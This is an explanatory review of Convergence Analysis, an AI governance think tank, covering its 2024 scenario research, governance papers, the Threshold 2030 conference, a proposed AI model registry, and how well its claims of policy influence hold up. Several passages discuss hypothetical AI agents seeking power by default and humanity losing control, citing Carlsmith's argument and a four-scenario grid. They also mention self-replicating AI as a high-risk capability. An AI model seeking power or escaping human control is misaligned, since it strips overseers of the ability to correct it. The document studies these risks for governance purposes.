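# Convergence Analysis's annual reviews of its AI scenario and governance research

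## What is Convergence Analysis, and how did it become a research institute?

Convergence Analysis is a small non-profit think tank that studies how advanced artificial intelligence might develop and how society should govern it. Justin Shovelain and David Kristoffersson founded it, and Kristoffersson is its chief executive. Its donation page lists it as a tax-exempt US charity based in Berkeley, California, though its staff are spread across the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Portugal. It began as a loose research collaboration and relaunched in March 2024 as a research institute with a larger team and a narrower focus. A year later it published its *2024 Impact Review*, which was both an account of the institute's first full year and a request for funding.

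### The ideas behind the work

The organisation exists to reduce existential risk (x-risk for short), meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. A worldwide dictatorship that never ended would count, even if nobody died when it took power. Kristoffersson has argued on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement, that the chance of a catastrophe fairly soon is reason enough to work on such risks. Many people in the field justify the work by the enormous number of people who might live in the far future, but he argues that the case doesn't need this premise. When he first made the argument, in 2020, he assumed a great technological transformation within 50 years, which he meant as a cautious figure. He later wrote that his own guess at the time might have been 20 to 30 years, and that by 2025 it might have been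 10.

The transformation he has in mind is transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition leaves open how the system works and whether it thinks like a person. Convergence Analysis adopted TAI as its milestone because the term is about effects on society and earlier writers had already defined it well. Its May 2024 research agenda, *AI Clarity*, is mainly concerned with speed, because if TAI arrives within a decade, society will have little time to adapt, and those futures are probably among the most dangerous.

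Nobody can reliably predict when TAI will arrive or what the first such systems will be like. The organisation therefore prefers scenario planning, which means working out several plausible futures and testing strategies against each, instead of forecasting one outcome. Kristoffersson and Cheng (2024) describe two stages in *Announcing Convergence Analysis*. Researchers first pick the parameters on which possible futures differ and combine them into scenarios. They then collect proposed strategies, judge how each would perform in each scenario, and recommend those that best reduce existential risk across all the plausible scenarios.

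Two yes-or-no parameters, such as whether TAI arrives before 2035 and whether it seeks power without being asked to, give four scenarios. Ten would give 1,024, so the method depends heavily on choosing the few parameters that matter. It also favours options that help across many scenarios, so a treaty that helps somewhat in all four can rank above a technical fix that works perfectly in one and fails in the other three.

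A theory of change is an organisation's account of how its activities are supposed to lead to the results it wants. The one behind the relaunch is to understand the problem, describe concretely what people can do about it, and spread that information widely and precisely. To judge whether these steps lead to the intended results, it helps to separate output, outcome and impact. An output is something the organisation produces, such as a report on AI regulation. If an official reads the report and copies a paragraph into a draft rule, that is an outcome. Impact is the difference between that rule and the one the official would have written without the report, which may be zero. An organisation can count its outputs but can only estimate its impact, because nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

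### From collaboration to institution, 2017 to 2023

Kristoffersson and Shovelain started working together on existential risk in 2017 and called their work strategy research. In an early article with Siebe Rozendal, they distinguished it from research into values, research into tactics, and two supporting kinds, informing and improvement research. They also proposed a model of the value of additional work of each type. The founders set up Convergence Analysis because they thought there should be "a lot more strategy research", and they considered cause prioritisation, which compares problems to decide which deserve attention first, among its most important forms.

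The early publications were accordingly abstract. One was a structured collection of "crucial questions for longtermists", with a follow-up on the best timing of work and donations. Others warned that developing or sharing true information can do harm. A January 2020 post used vector fields, a tool from mathematics and physics, to picture a person's preferences and make them consistent. Kristoffersson and Cheng wrote that the founders published only some of their findings from these years and also advised outside groups such as Lionheart Ventures.

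AI was one subject among several. The donation page still has a description from this older period, which lists AI with nuclear technology and bioengineering as sources of both opportunity and peril. It identifies the core activity as interdisciplinary basic research to give existential risk reduction "stronger theoretical foundations".

For 2021 to 2023, Kristoffersson and Cheng reported only that the organisation laid the foundation for a research institution and built a larger team. Convergence Analysis appears to have published no review of 2023, so the account of that year relies on Kristoffersson and Cheng's announcement and the organisation's tax filing, supplemented by its dated forum posts.

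The filing, as reproduced in Impala's *CONVERGENCE ANALYSIS*, an online profile of the charity, lists three programmes. The largest, existential risk strategy, took a little under three-fifths of programme spending. For this programme, staff studied AI developments and their risks to civilisation, and advised leading AI organisations on safe and ethical decisions.

A second programme modelled cooperation between groups that compete to build advanced AI. Its researchers substantially revised their basic model of that competition and added a tool for Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times with random inputs to see how the results vary. They also finished an early draft of a paper on windfall clauses, in which AI companies promise to share extreme profits. The third programme, on pandemics, covered simulated outbreaks, economics and policy proposals.

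The staff's public posts that year ranged just as widely. The tag page *Convergence Analysis (org)* on LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion is about AI, has ten posts dated between April and November 2023. Several dealt with alignment, the technical problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. One of these suggested optimising AI for "wisdom", and another applied information theory to confining a superintelligence. Another post discussed the risks and rewards of interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside AI models. One was about making AI evaluations (tests of what a model can and will do) safer, and one was a short story.

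Two more posts covered the UK government's AI taskforce and its AI safety summit. The first scored 84 points in readers' votes, while none of the other nine scored more than 31. But the work on evaluations did reach some people outside Convergence. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, a survey of the field, lists Shovelain and his colleague Elliot McKernon among the critics of evaluation research.

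### The relaunch of March 2024

Kristoffersson and his colleague Deric Cheng announced the new institute on 7 March 2024. They wrote that timelines to advanced AI had shortened and that society urgently needed clarity about the paths ahead. They described three programmes, one for each link in the theory of change.

Scenario Research was to map possible futures, beginning with those in which AI becomes transformative in fewer than 15 years. Governance Recommendations Research responded to a complaint that dozens of people had publicly called for AI policies, but many of their proposals had never been examined in detail for feasibility, effectiveness or the harmful side effects they might have. A policymaker or chief executive who wanted an informed view had to spend weeks on scattered material. The third programme, AI Awareness, would tell the public and policymakers about realistic scenarios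 and practical solutions through books, a podcast and similar means. By the time of the *2024 Impact Review*, the first two programmes had become AI Clarity and AI Governance.

The institute's research had narrowed considerably. None of the three programmes covered pandemic defence or the modelling of AI cooperation, and the 2024 review includes no pandemic work. The institute's method had also changed, as is clearest from topics it covered in both years. In May 2023 staff posted about how to make AI evaluations safer; in March 2024 they posted a review of how governments regulate them. In October 2023 Justin Bullock, a senior researcher, wrote about whether developers should release their models openly; in April 2024 the institute surveyed the regulation of open-source AI. Of the 19 posts from 2024 on the LessWrong page, seven have the subtitle "A Regulatory Review", most of the rest concern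 scenarios, timelines or particular policies, and almost none are speculative alignment proposals of the kind that had appeared earlier.

The awareness programme was less of a break, because it gathered projects already under way. Bullock was an editor of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, on which work had started in 2020. Christopher DiCarlo, another senior researcher, was writing *Building a God*, a book for general readers, and already had a fortnightly podcast. Kristoffersson and Cheng put the handbook under awareness, but a year later the organisation counted it under governance.

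The announcement committed the institute to a list of products within three months:

- a report on its theory of change, in the form of a high-level strategic plan for reducing existential risk from TAI;
- research agendas for the scenario and governance programmes;
- *2024 State of the AI Regulatory Landscape*, a summary of government regulation for AI safety;
- a paper on a possible US register of AI chips, covering the global context, implementation, feasibility and unwanted side effects;
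- a series of articles with results from the scenario research;
- *All Thinks Considered*, DiCarlo's podcast on critical thinking and open dialogue, with AI thought leaders among the guests.

The institute's main promise for the year was to publish its scenario work as it went along and compile it into "two major technical reports in 2024". This commitment is the easiest to check because it has a number and a deadline. Kristoffersson and Cheng also promised a series of detailed reports on specific regulatory proposals, such as chip registration and AI incident databases, but did not say how many or when. The chip paper came out on 12 April and the regulatory survey on 28 May, both within the three months.

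The announcement got a modest reception, with 46 points on the EA Forum. The copy Convergence Analysis posted on LessWrong got 23 points and one comment.

### Who works there

The published staff figures for 2024 do not agree. In March, Kristoffersson and Cheng described a team of 10, assembled over the previous year, with backgrounds ranging from technical alignment and hardware to ethics and mathematics. The *2024 Impact Review* reports 8 staff at the start of the year and 9 at the end, with one departure and two arrivals. Harry Day, the first chief operating officer, left; Michael Keough took over operations and Gwyn Glasser joined as a researcher. Perhaps the March figure included contractors or advisers, but neither document has a list of names that would settle it.

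Kristoffersson thought that effective altruist and AI safety groups recruited too much from their own circles, and he tried to hire more widely without losing focus on the mission. He wrote on the EA Forum that candidates didn't need to know the field's jargon, but they had to care about having an impact and to have thought seriously about AI risk and the chance that advanced AI comes fairly soon.

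### The 2024 Impact Review as a document

Kristoffersson posted the *2024 Impact Review* on the EA Forum on 24 March 2025, and it also appeared on LessWrong. Many of the people who fund and staff work on existential risk read both forums, which suggests that they were the intended audience. The review opens with the year's main results, then goes through the three programmes, listing "key outputs" for most areas of work. It then covers staff, budget and the publications of January and February 2025, followed by plans for the rest of 2025 and an appeal to donors.

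The funding appeal has three levels. The lowest would keep the existing team of nine at work for another year. The middle level would pay for five more people, including a communications director and a fundraiser, and the highest for eleven. In the next section, "The case for funding Convergence", the organisation presents the year's work as a "significant impact on AI safety" achieved by a small team.

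Many charities report to their donors and ask for more money in the same document, which is reasonable but affects how one should read the review. The writers chose what to include with a funding decision in view, and they gave no heading to failures or missed plans, although they mentioned a few setbacks in passing. They also used the word "impact" loosely. Much of what they list under it is output in the sense defined above, such as articles, page counts and podcast episodes. The claims of influence on regulators are mostly about outcomes, but the review contains no estimate of what would have happened without the organisation's work.

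The organisation had started out asking whether it could combine efficiency with deep intellectual work, big-picture research with actionable research, and open academic inquiry with the focus of a startup, and how any of this would reduce existential risk. In the conclusion, it returned to these questions and answered that the year had brought "some very promising successes".

Readers on the EA Forum gave the review 39 points, slightly fewer than the announcement had received a year before. It received no comments, while another post from the same day drew 30. This is common for organisational updates and is weak evidence of anything, but it means that nobody on the forum asked the organisation about its claims.

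## What did the scenario research produce, and did it follow the plan?

AI Clarity, the scenario programme, started from a criticism of forecasting. Katzke (2024), in *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, pointed out that AI experts disagree widely about the future of their field and give different answers when a question is reworded. Specialist forecasters had done little better. In a 2019 tournament on AI progress, predictions on the forecasting site Metaculus only narrowly beat chance. The Forecasting Research Institute later had domain experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction, debate existential risks for months, and the two groups still did not converge on AI. Katzke therefore proposed scenario planning as a complement to forecasting. Planners can use it to test strategies and to identify which questions most need a forecast.

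### How the method works

A planner can combine parameters that have more than two possible values. In Katzke's example, either artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at all cognitive tasks) arrives in about five years, or it arrives in about 20, or business continues as usual. The outlook for alignment is optimistic, intermediate or pessimistic. The planner can then test each strategy in the nine resulting scenarios.

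It is important to consider parameters such as timelines and alignment difficulty together, because they interact. Someone worried about AI would probably choose AGI in 20 years over AGI in five, and easy alignment over hard. But if alignment turned out to be easy, five years might be better than 20, since the benefits would come sooner.

Because the number of combinations grows so quickly, Katzke thought people could work by hand with at most about four to six parameters. Hua and Belfield studied EU competition law under different AI futures. Their parameters allowed 486 combinations, so they examined each parameter separately. Kilian and colleagues listed 14 parameters with more than 15 million combinations, surveyed experts on each parameter, and used a computational method to identify four clusters of answers. Katzke thought those clusters could be no better as predictions than the expert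 forecasts they were based on.

Readers challenged that judgement in the comments on *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*. The post drew 12 comments on LessWrong, more than any other 2024 Convergence post on the *Convergence Analysis (org)* tag page. One reader argued that experts who disagree about when AGI will arrive may still agree about what would follow from an early or late arrival. Scenarios based on those agreed connections could then be more accurate than the raw forecasts. Katzke accepted this in principle but doubted that experts agree on enough of the connections. Fourteen parameters make 91 pairs, and Katzke wanted data on whether experts' conditional forecasts converge at all.

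A commenter also objected to the evidence from the tournament. A superforecaster who took part had written that he noticed nobody there with substantial expertise in machine learning, and the commenter thought this explained most of the deadlock. The commenter believed that the people best at predicting AI progress mostly work at the leading labs and can't share what they know. If so, the deadlock is evidence of poor recruitment more than of AI progress being unpredictable. That weakens one of Katzke's arguments, but policymakers would still lack the good public forecasts they would need to do without scenarios.

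### Four futures for AI agents

Katzke tried the method on a small grid in April 2024, in Convergence Analysis' *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*. The paper starts from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's argument that people will build AI systems that make and carry out plans, that some of those systems will seek power in unintended ways, and that humanity could permanently lose control. Katzke reduced this argument to two parameters: whether TAI will take the form of agents, with something like beliefs, desires and intentions, and whether such agents will seek power by default.

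The usual reason to expect power-seeking is that power helps with almost any goal. Another philosopher, Dmitri Gallow, had objected that it does not help with every goal. For example, hoarding resources would only delay an agent whose sole goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as fast as possible. Across goals picked at random, Gallow found a bias of unknown strength towards keeping one's options open. Katzke answered that developers won't pick goals at random. They will probably train agents on human data to do what humans want, and money and status help with many human goals. Even so, a very capable agent might act on a collection of separate habits and never reason its way to seizing power.

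It is just as uncertain whether TAI will consist of agents in this sense. Eric Drexler had proposed that superintelligence could be a collection of services, each with a bounded task such as translation. Katzke thought this possible, but suspected that competition would push developers towards agents if agents were the easier way to automate valuable work. The two parameters give four scenarios, each with its own response:

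| | Agents seek power by default | Agents do not seek power by default |
|---|---|---|
| **TAI is agentic by default** | Don't build TAI | Treat AIs as collaborators; deal with other threats first |
| **TAI is not agentic by default** | Don't build agents; develop defences against them quickly | Use AIs as tools; guard against misuse and similar threats |

In the bottom-left cell, the least obvious one, TAI is safe as long as everyone builds only services. A single developer who built an agent could endanger everybody, though the services themselves might provide a defence. In the top-right cell, agents might deserve moral consideration, and people might have to treat them as peers.

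Katzke called this part speculative and attached no probabilities to the cells. The paper gives each scenario a response that suits it, but omits the last step of scenario planning, which is to ask how a single response would fare in all four. A government that doesn't know which cell it is in needs that comparison. For instance, "Don't build TAI" prevents a catastrophe in the top-left cell, but in the bottom-right it gives up enormous benefits to avoid threats that milder measures might handle.

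### Theories of victory

To compare strategies, a planner also needs a standard of success. In June 2024, Convergence researchers argued in *AI governance needs a theory of victory* that the field had mostly defined its aims by what it wanted to avoid. A theory of victory, a term from warfare, combines an endgame with a strategy for reaching it. Their preferred endgame was existential security, a state in which AI poses negligible existential risk, either permanently or at least until people have had time to work out what future they want. It must also keep humanity's options open, so a safe but permanent dystopia would not qualify. The strategy has to be plausible and actionable, and the theory should work across different scenarios.

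They insisted on "negligible" because a steady risk accumulates over time. Katzke had already calculated that at 1% a year, the chance of catastrophe within a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. But the June paper's threshold, an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years, is less strict than it sounds. If that time is 500 years and the risk is constant, the chance of catastrophe within a century is still about 18%, which few people would call negligible.

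The paper compares three theories of victory. The first is an international moratorium on AI development beyond some threshold. A moratorium would provide security while it held, and humanity could lift it later. But every state would have reason to cheat, because transformative AI could give its owner a decisive advantage, and enforcement would need unprecedented control over computing power. The researchers found the record of such cooperation mixed, because treaties have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons but have done less to bring about disarmament.

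An "AI Leviathan" would solve the enforcement problem by using TAI to stop anyone else from building TAI. Several powers might set up the Leviathan by agreement, or the first developer might impose it alone, much as Bertrand Russell suggested in 1945 that the United States use its temporary nuclear monopoly to compel disarmament elsewhere. The plan works only if people can control the Leviathan, and if they make a mistake in building it, they may never be able to correct it.

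Defensive acceleration, a term from Vitalik Buterin, the founder of Ethereum, means steering research so that AI's defensive uses stay ahead of its offensive ones. It doesn't permanently rule out any technology. But private companies currently lead AI development, and they have little profit incentive to put defence first. It is also often unclear in advance whether a technology will favour defence or offence. The researchers thought defensive acceleration might work better alongside a moratorium than alone.

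They declined to say which theory of victory was best, and asked others to state their own theories openly. One LessWrong reader did so, favouring the Leviathan with a temporary pause for alignment research. The reader argued that a lasting moratorium would eventually have to cover personal computers, because better algorithms would let ordinary machines run dangerous models. Notes on the paper by BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that runs courses on AI safety, describe a theory of victory as similar to a strategy but perhaps "less action-oriented".

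The programme became more practical in July 2024 with *AI Emergency Preparedness*, which Convergence wrote with outside collaborators. The paper examines whether the US federal government could detect and respond to three emergencies: loss of control over an AI system, theft of a model, and a biological weapon developed with AI.

### Testing three strategies

In December 2024 Convergence and Sammy Martin of Polaris Ventures published *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, which comes closest to the full method. They compared three strategies that resemble the theories of victory but concern what to do in the next few years. Under Cooperative Development, national and international regulation favours trustworthy developers, whose aligned systems then protect everyone else. Under Strategic Advantage, the United States or an alliance takes over its AI labs, in law or in practice, and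 races to build aligned TAI first. A Global Moratorium slows or halts the most advanced development to gain time.

The grid varies timelines, from about three years to more than 30, and alignment difficulty, from easy, where existing techniques are enough, to impossible. Cooperative Development is the strongest strategy whenever timelines are long, because decades of work may solve even a hard alignment problem. Strategic Advantage becomes stronger when timelines are short and alignment is easy or moderately hard, since there is less time to negotiate and a greater risk of misuse. The moratorium is strongest when timelines are short and alignment is very hard, because it hardly matters who builds a system that nobody can control. It also becomes stronger when TAI is only two or three years away, even if alignment is fairly easy.

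Two assumptions limit these conclusions. The authors treated all three strategies as feasible in principle, although they thought a moratorium would be the hardest to get adopted. They also assumed no initial preference among the three, which they admitted is unrealistic. The grid therefore shows which way timelines and alignment difficulty should shift a person's view. Someone who expects Strategic Advantage to cause a war may still rightly reject it in every cell.

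For a government that doesn't know which cell it is in, the more useful result is how hard it would be to change strategy later. Moving from Cooperative Development to a moratorium means tightening rules that already exist. Leaving Strategic Advantage is much harder, because the race will have destroyed the trust that cooperation needs. A government could later move from a moratorium to cooperation, but AI progress might then be abrupt if chips had kept improving in the meantime. The authors therefore made Cooperative Development the default, provided it can work.

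### Threshold 2030

For its largest event, the programme shifted from existential risk to economics. On 30 and 31 October 2024, Convergence and Metaculus held a conference in Boston on how AI might affect the economy by 2030, with support from the Future of Life Institute. Convergence Analysis' *Convergence 2024 Impact Review* reports 25 experts, while *Conference Report*, by Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2025), reports 30. *Conference Report* lists the hosts among the organisations represented, so its count may include the hosts' own people.

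The organisers gave everyone three scenarios for 2030. In the mildest, AI systems are better versions of the language models of 2024 and still act only when people direct them. In the middle one, they outperform people on 95% of well-defined tasks but can't combine them into a whole job. In the most extreme, they surpass people at all cognitive work and can replace almost any employee.

On the first day the participants set aside their expectations and wrote descriptions of each world, more than 100 pages in total. They described modest unemployment in the mildest scenario and rates of up to 40% in the most extreme, with governments paying a universal basic income. Wealth would flow to owners of capital and countries that led in AI.

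On the second day, five groups drew causal models of productivity, the spread of AI, income inequality, the economies of developing countries and quality of life. These diagrams link measurable facts to economic outcomes. For instance, looser regulation of AI drug testing might shorten clinical trials and so raise productivity. The group on developing countries saw these countries as suppliers of energy and raw materials to the AI industry, but expected demand for their service exports to fall.

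For the forecasts, participants returned to their own expectations, which were more modest. By 2030 they predicted 6% more physicians, 9% fewer programmers, a 2% rise in global unemployment and a stable share of income for labour. After a debate on labour's share, most people at the conference still expected it to change little by 2030.

Cheng and colleagues took the contrast as a sign that AI will spread slowly even if its abilities grow fast. Some participants argued this, but the forecasts alone can't show it, because the participants may have thought the extreme scenario unlikely. If that scenario would add 35 percentage points to unemployment and the other two nothing, a person who gave it a 6% chance would expect an average rise of about two points, however quickly AI spread. To separate the two explanations, the organisers would have needed forecasts conditional on each scenario. The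 groups used their causal models to make some for the extreme scenario, but the headline figures are not among them.

The conference also identified a lack of concrete economic policies for a world with very capable AI. This led to the AGI Social Contract, which Convergence Analysis described in March 2025 as its largest current initiative. The organisation planned an anthology of expert essays and a fellowship in which junior researchers would work on economic policy, in cooperation with the Supervised Program for Alignment Research. It justified the project by saying there were no concrete policy proposals for the economy after AGI. This was an exaggeration, because its own staff had drafted a paper in 2023 on windfall clauses, which are one such proposal.

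Deric Cheng published *Forging A New AGI Social Contract* in the project's newsletter on 10 April 2025. In May 2026 it was still the latest entry on the *Convergence Analysis (org)* page. This is poor evidence that the work stopped, since the page is incomplete and omits even the paper on theories of victory.

### Seven routes to early TAI

AI Clarity had promised special attention to short timelines. In March 2024, Zershaaneh Qureshi collected and compared recent predictions in Convergence Analysis' *Timelines to Transformative AI*. A post in May explained a forecasting model by the research organisation Epoch. The May post received 65 points, the most of any 2024 post on the LessWrong page.

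Qureshi's *Pathways to Short AI Timelines* followed in February 2025. Its forum summary, Convergence Analysis' *Pathways to short TAI timelines*, argues that transformative AI could plausibly arrive by 2035. One mechanism is compute scaling, in which developers train similar systems with more computing power. The other is recursive improvement, in which better AI speeds up AI progress. This can happen directly, when AI systems do the research themselves, or indirectly. For example, AI products might earn money that pays for more chips, or rivalry between states might speed up investment. A reader of *Timelines to Transformative AI* had asked whether the later work would cover such social and political effects, and Qureshi had agreed that covering them would be valuable.

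Five of the seven scenarios rely on these mechanisms. In "Straight Path", scaling continues to work. In "Rising Tide", scaling hits a serious obstacle, such as cost, and indirect feedback gets it moving again. Scaling hits the same obstacle in "New Spark" and "New Engine", but automated research takes over. In "New Spark", it only maintains the pace of progress, so AI must already be close to TAI. In "New Engine", it accelerates progress enough to reach TAI from much further away. In "Dual Engine", scaling and automated research work together. In the remaining two scenarios, a new approach to AI development produces TAI without relying much on either mechanism.

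Qureshi discussed sceptics' objections at length. Data, investment or electricity might run short, and automated researchers might find each improvement harder than the last. Qureshi still concluded that having so many plausible routes should strengthen belief in short timelines. The number of routes alone is weak evidence, because one can always divide a possibility into more scenarios without making it any likelier. The argument is stronger where the routes fail for different reasons. A shortage of computing power that ended "Straight Path" could leave "New Engine" intact, so finding one obstacle is not enough to rule out short timelines.

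The report also mentions that detailed scenarios might show people faster ways to build advanced AI, a risk Convergence Analysis had listed in its research agenda. To address it, the organization planned to publish general insights and withhold specific technical details. The scenarios in Qureshi's summary are broad enough to fit that plan.

### What arrived, and when

Convergence Analysis delivered the smaller pieces of work it had promised. The scenario research agenda and four articles had appeared by early May, within the three months that Kristoffersson and Cheng had allowed. The agenda mentioned two more posts in preparation. The one on theories of victory came out in June, but the one on short timelines grew into a book-length report and did not come out until February 2025. Convergence Analysis gives its length as 171 pages, while Qureshi gave 140 for the PDF version in the announcement.

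The two major technical reports did not appear in 2024. In its May agenda, eight weeks after the announcement, the team mentioned only blog posts on two themes, exploring scenarios and evaluating strategies. Each theme may have been meant to become a report. The year's AI Clarity publications totaled just over 170 pages, and the impact review does not mention the missing reports.

The closest match to the plan is two long reports published in February 2025, about two months after the deadline: *Pathways* and the 200-page account of Threshold 2030. Neither compiles the earlier articles as promised. *Pathways* fits the first theme well, but the Threshold report covers a conference that was not in the March plan, and more than half of it consists of the participants' writing and results. No report of comparable length evaluates strategies, so the programme produced much more on what might happen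 than on what to do about it, although its method was meant to end in recommendations.

The AI Scenarios Network, which Convergence set up in July 2024, was also an addition to the plan. The impact review presents it as the first coalition of scenario researchers from different organisations, with more than 30 members. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank that took part, described it more modestly as "an informal study group", where researchers met regularly to criticise each other's scenarios. CFG also got informal feedback from Convergence's scenario programme while preparing its own study, but it looked to others, including the RAND Corporation, Shell and the UN's climate panel, for models of how to build scenarios.

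CFG carried out the combining step on a larger scale than Convergence had. Its staff cut 25 parameters to nine and gave each a yes or no value, which produced 512 combinations. They discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten types. The result, *The future of AI*, has five scenarios with two endings each, ranging from a plateau in AI progress to an intelligence explosion. AI Clarity had prioritized the fast end of that range and, apart from the mildest scenario at Threshold 2030, did little work on futures with slow progress.

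## Do the claims of policy influence and public reach hold up?

Most of the organisation's concrete proposals came from its second programme, AI Governance, and its claims to have influenced regulators are based on that work. Convergence Analysis says it played a part in a US reporting rule, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a report for the Paris AI summit and a proposal that reached a committee of Congress. The US rule has the fullest public record, and the dates in that record do not fit part of the organisation's claim.

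### The governance publications

*2024 State of the AI Regulatory Landscape* compares how the United States, the European Union and China regulate AI. It began as a series of about ten posts, each on one area such as incident reporting, cybersecurity or open-source models. One of the posts, *AI Model Registries*, describes the series as a primer for policymakers, researchers and others who want an overview. According to the impact review, the survey was the most widely read of Convergence Analysis's 2024 publications, though the review gives no figure, and BlueDot Impact added it to its AI governance curriculum.

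*Evaluating An AI Chip Registration Policy*, from April 2024, assesses a register of the specialised chips that developers need for advanced AI. It recommends registering chips at manufacture, tracing them and building security measures into the hardware. *Soft Nationalization*, from August, describes how the US government could gain control over AI companies without taking ownership of them, including which policy levers are available and when officials might use them. A duty to report training runs to the government would be a mild example. Convergence Analysis reports that researchers at the US AI Safety Institute, the Harvard AI Student Team and the legal think tank LawAI used the paper, and that its staff presented it at Harvard.

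*The Manhattan Trap*, published in January 2025, argues that the assumptions behind a US race to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, also make the race extremely dangerous. People who want the United States to build ASI first presumably believe it would give its owner an overwhelming advantage. If they are right, a rival falling behind would have reason to attack before it was too late, and a system that powerful could do enormous damage if its builders lost control of it. The paper concludes that international cooperation is preferable and achievable.

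A supporter of the race could reply that control will be easy enough, or that the rival will cheat on any agreement. The organisation's own *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* gives the first reply some support, since it had rated racing more highly where time is short and alignment is not too hard. That rating is consistent with *The Manhattan Trap* if the risk of war is high enough to outweigh the advantage of racing in those conditions, but a supporter of the race would probably dispute that it is. Convergence Analysis reports more than 400 downloads of *The Manhattan Trap* within a month and "strongly positive written feedback", but does not say who gave the feedback. It also reports favourable responses to its other governance papers.

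*The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* is the largest item on the list and the hardest to credit to the new institute. Work on it began four years before the relaunch, and its 75 contributors include many people from outside the organisation. Bullock's work as an editor contributed to the field, but the book is weak evidence of what the institute could produce in a year.

The impact review is also inconsistent about the handbook's length, giving 49 chapters in two places and 50 in another. Its headline figure of 20 articles doesn't match the programme totals of 10 for AI Clarity and 9 for AI Governance. Adding the handbook would make 20, but the detailed lists include only nine written pieces for AI Clarity, alongside a conference and a network. These slips are small, and counting differently could have given a larger total, because the regulatory survey counts as one report but first appeared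 as about ten posts.

### The model registry proposal

The programme's most detailed proposal is for an AI model registry, a government register in which developers must record specified information about their powerful AI models. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, July 2023) had already called for one. Gillian Hadfield later wrote the full proposal with three Convergence researchers, and Cuéllar and O'Reilly collaborated on it.

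McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, argue that governments know far less about AI than about other industries with comparable risks. US food producers, drug manufacturers and holders of dangerous pathogens all have to register, while AI developers mostly choose what to disclose. In the authors' example of suitable thresholds, a developer would have to register a model that met any one of these conditions:

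- its training used at least 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer;
- its training data contained at least 10^14 tokens, which are words or pieces of words;
- it uses at least 10^12 active parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, when it runs;
- its training used at least 10^23 operations, and the model either learned mainly from data on a high-risk subject or demonstrably makes dangerous work in that area easier.

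The high-risk subjects are nuclear technology, chemical weapons, biology, cyberattacks and an AI system's ability to copy or improve itself. The authors set the thresholds so that no model deployed before January 2024 would qualify. They put the largest known training run at about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the first threshold.

Fixed thresholds go out of date, as the authors acknowledge. They cite estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight or nine months. If it halves every eight months, a developer could match a 10^26-operation model two years later with about 1.25 × 10^25 operations, well below the threshold. The authors therefore want governments to keep revising the thresholds and eventually replace them with tests of what models can do, though they thought the tests available in 2024 were not good enough.

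Developers would have to register before releasing a model to the public. They would record who they are, how open the model is, its size, the computing power used in training, and the amount and type of training data. They would also describe its general architecture, its purpose, its security and how they monitor it after release. The proposal sets tolerances of 10% for computing power and total parameters, and 5% for the amount of data. Developers would have to share the results of any safety tests they had done, but the registry would not require particular tests.

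The proposed registry would leave out several things that regulators might want. Developers would not have to disclose the sources or copyright status of their data, because companies guard this information and would fight the registry to protect it. They also would not have to say where their hardware is, since a leaked list of data centres could help saboteurs. To save work, related models could share an entry. A new version would need a full submission only if it exceeded the family's previous best by a set amount, such as 20%, in size, computing power, data or a dangerous capability. After two years, a new model would need a new family.

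Enforcement would rely mainly on the market. Businesses that use a powerful model would have to check that its developer had registered it, much as banks must check the identity of their customers. This would make an unregistered model hard to sell. Governments could also fine developers a percentage of annual turnover. The register would be confidential, but anyone could look up whether a particular model was on it.

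The scheme is deliberately modest, with no licences or compulsory safety standards. Its largest gap is the period before release, so a company that used a dangerous model only internally would not have to register it. McKernon and colleagues accept that a model can do harm during testing, or if someone steals it, but they judged that earlier registration would demand much more of governments and developers.

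### The US reporting rule

The claims of influence rest on consultations, citations and adopted recommendations, which differ in strength as evidence. An official who consults an organisation may ignore everything it suggests. A citation shows that a writer knew of a work, but the writer may have cited it only to disagree. McKernon and colleagues, for example, cite the US reporting rule mainly to criticise its timetable. A recommendation adopted in a government document is much better evidence, but the drafters may have planned the same wording anyway or heard the same suggestion from many others.

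Convergence Analysis makes two slightly different claims about the US rule. In the overview, it says its consultation with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency responsible for export controls, "directly informed" the bureau's proposed rule. In the more detailed account, it says the *AI Model Registries* report influenced US regulation "through formal consultation" with BIS.

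BIS announced the proposed rule on 9 September 2024 in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers*, and the text appeared two days later in the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal. The registries report is dated September 2024 but went online on 12 October and discusses the proposal, so the published version can't have shaped it. An earlier draft could have, and so could conversations with Convergence staff, who had published the survey's post on registries that spring.

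The contents of the rule don't point to Convergence either. BIS explained that President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dictated much of what companies would have to report. The order covered training plans, security, ownership of the model's parameters, and the results of tests in which people try to make the model misbehave. BIS had also sent developers a compulsory survey on these subjects in January 2024, about six weeks before Convergence relaunched. The rule and the registry proposal share the threshold of 10^26 operations, but both took it from the order. Elsewhere they differ considerably:

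| | BIS proposed rule | Registry proposal |
|---|---|---|
| **What triggers reporting** | A training run above 10^26 operations, or a very large computing cluster | Any of four thresholds for computing power, data, size or high-risk subjects |
| **When reporting starts** | Up to six months before the activity | Before public release |
| **How often developers report** | Every quarter | Twice a year |
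| **What the public can see** | Nothing | Whether a model is on the register |

An adviser to BIS would have had the most room to influence what the order left open, such as the reporting schedule. McKernon and colleagues disagreed with BIS about the schedule, arguing that quarterly reports would put constant pressure on developers and add little information about safety. They may have overestimated the burden. BIS expected at most 15 companies to exceed the thresholds and estimated the total work at 5,000 hours a year. Split equally among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. A company with nothing new to report could simply say so.

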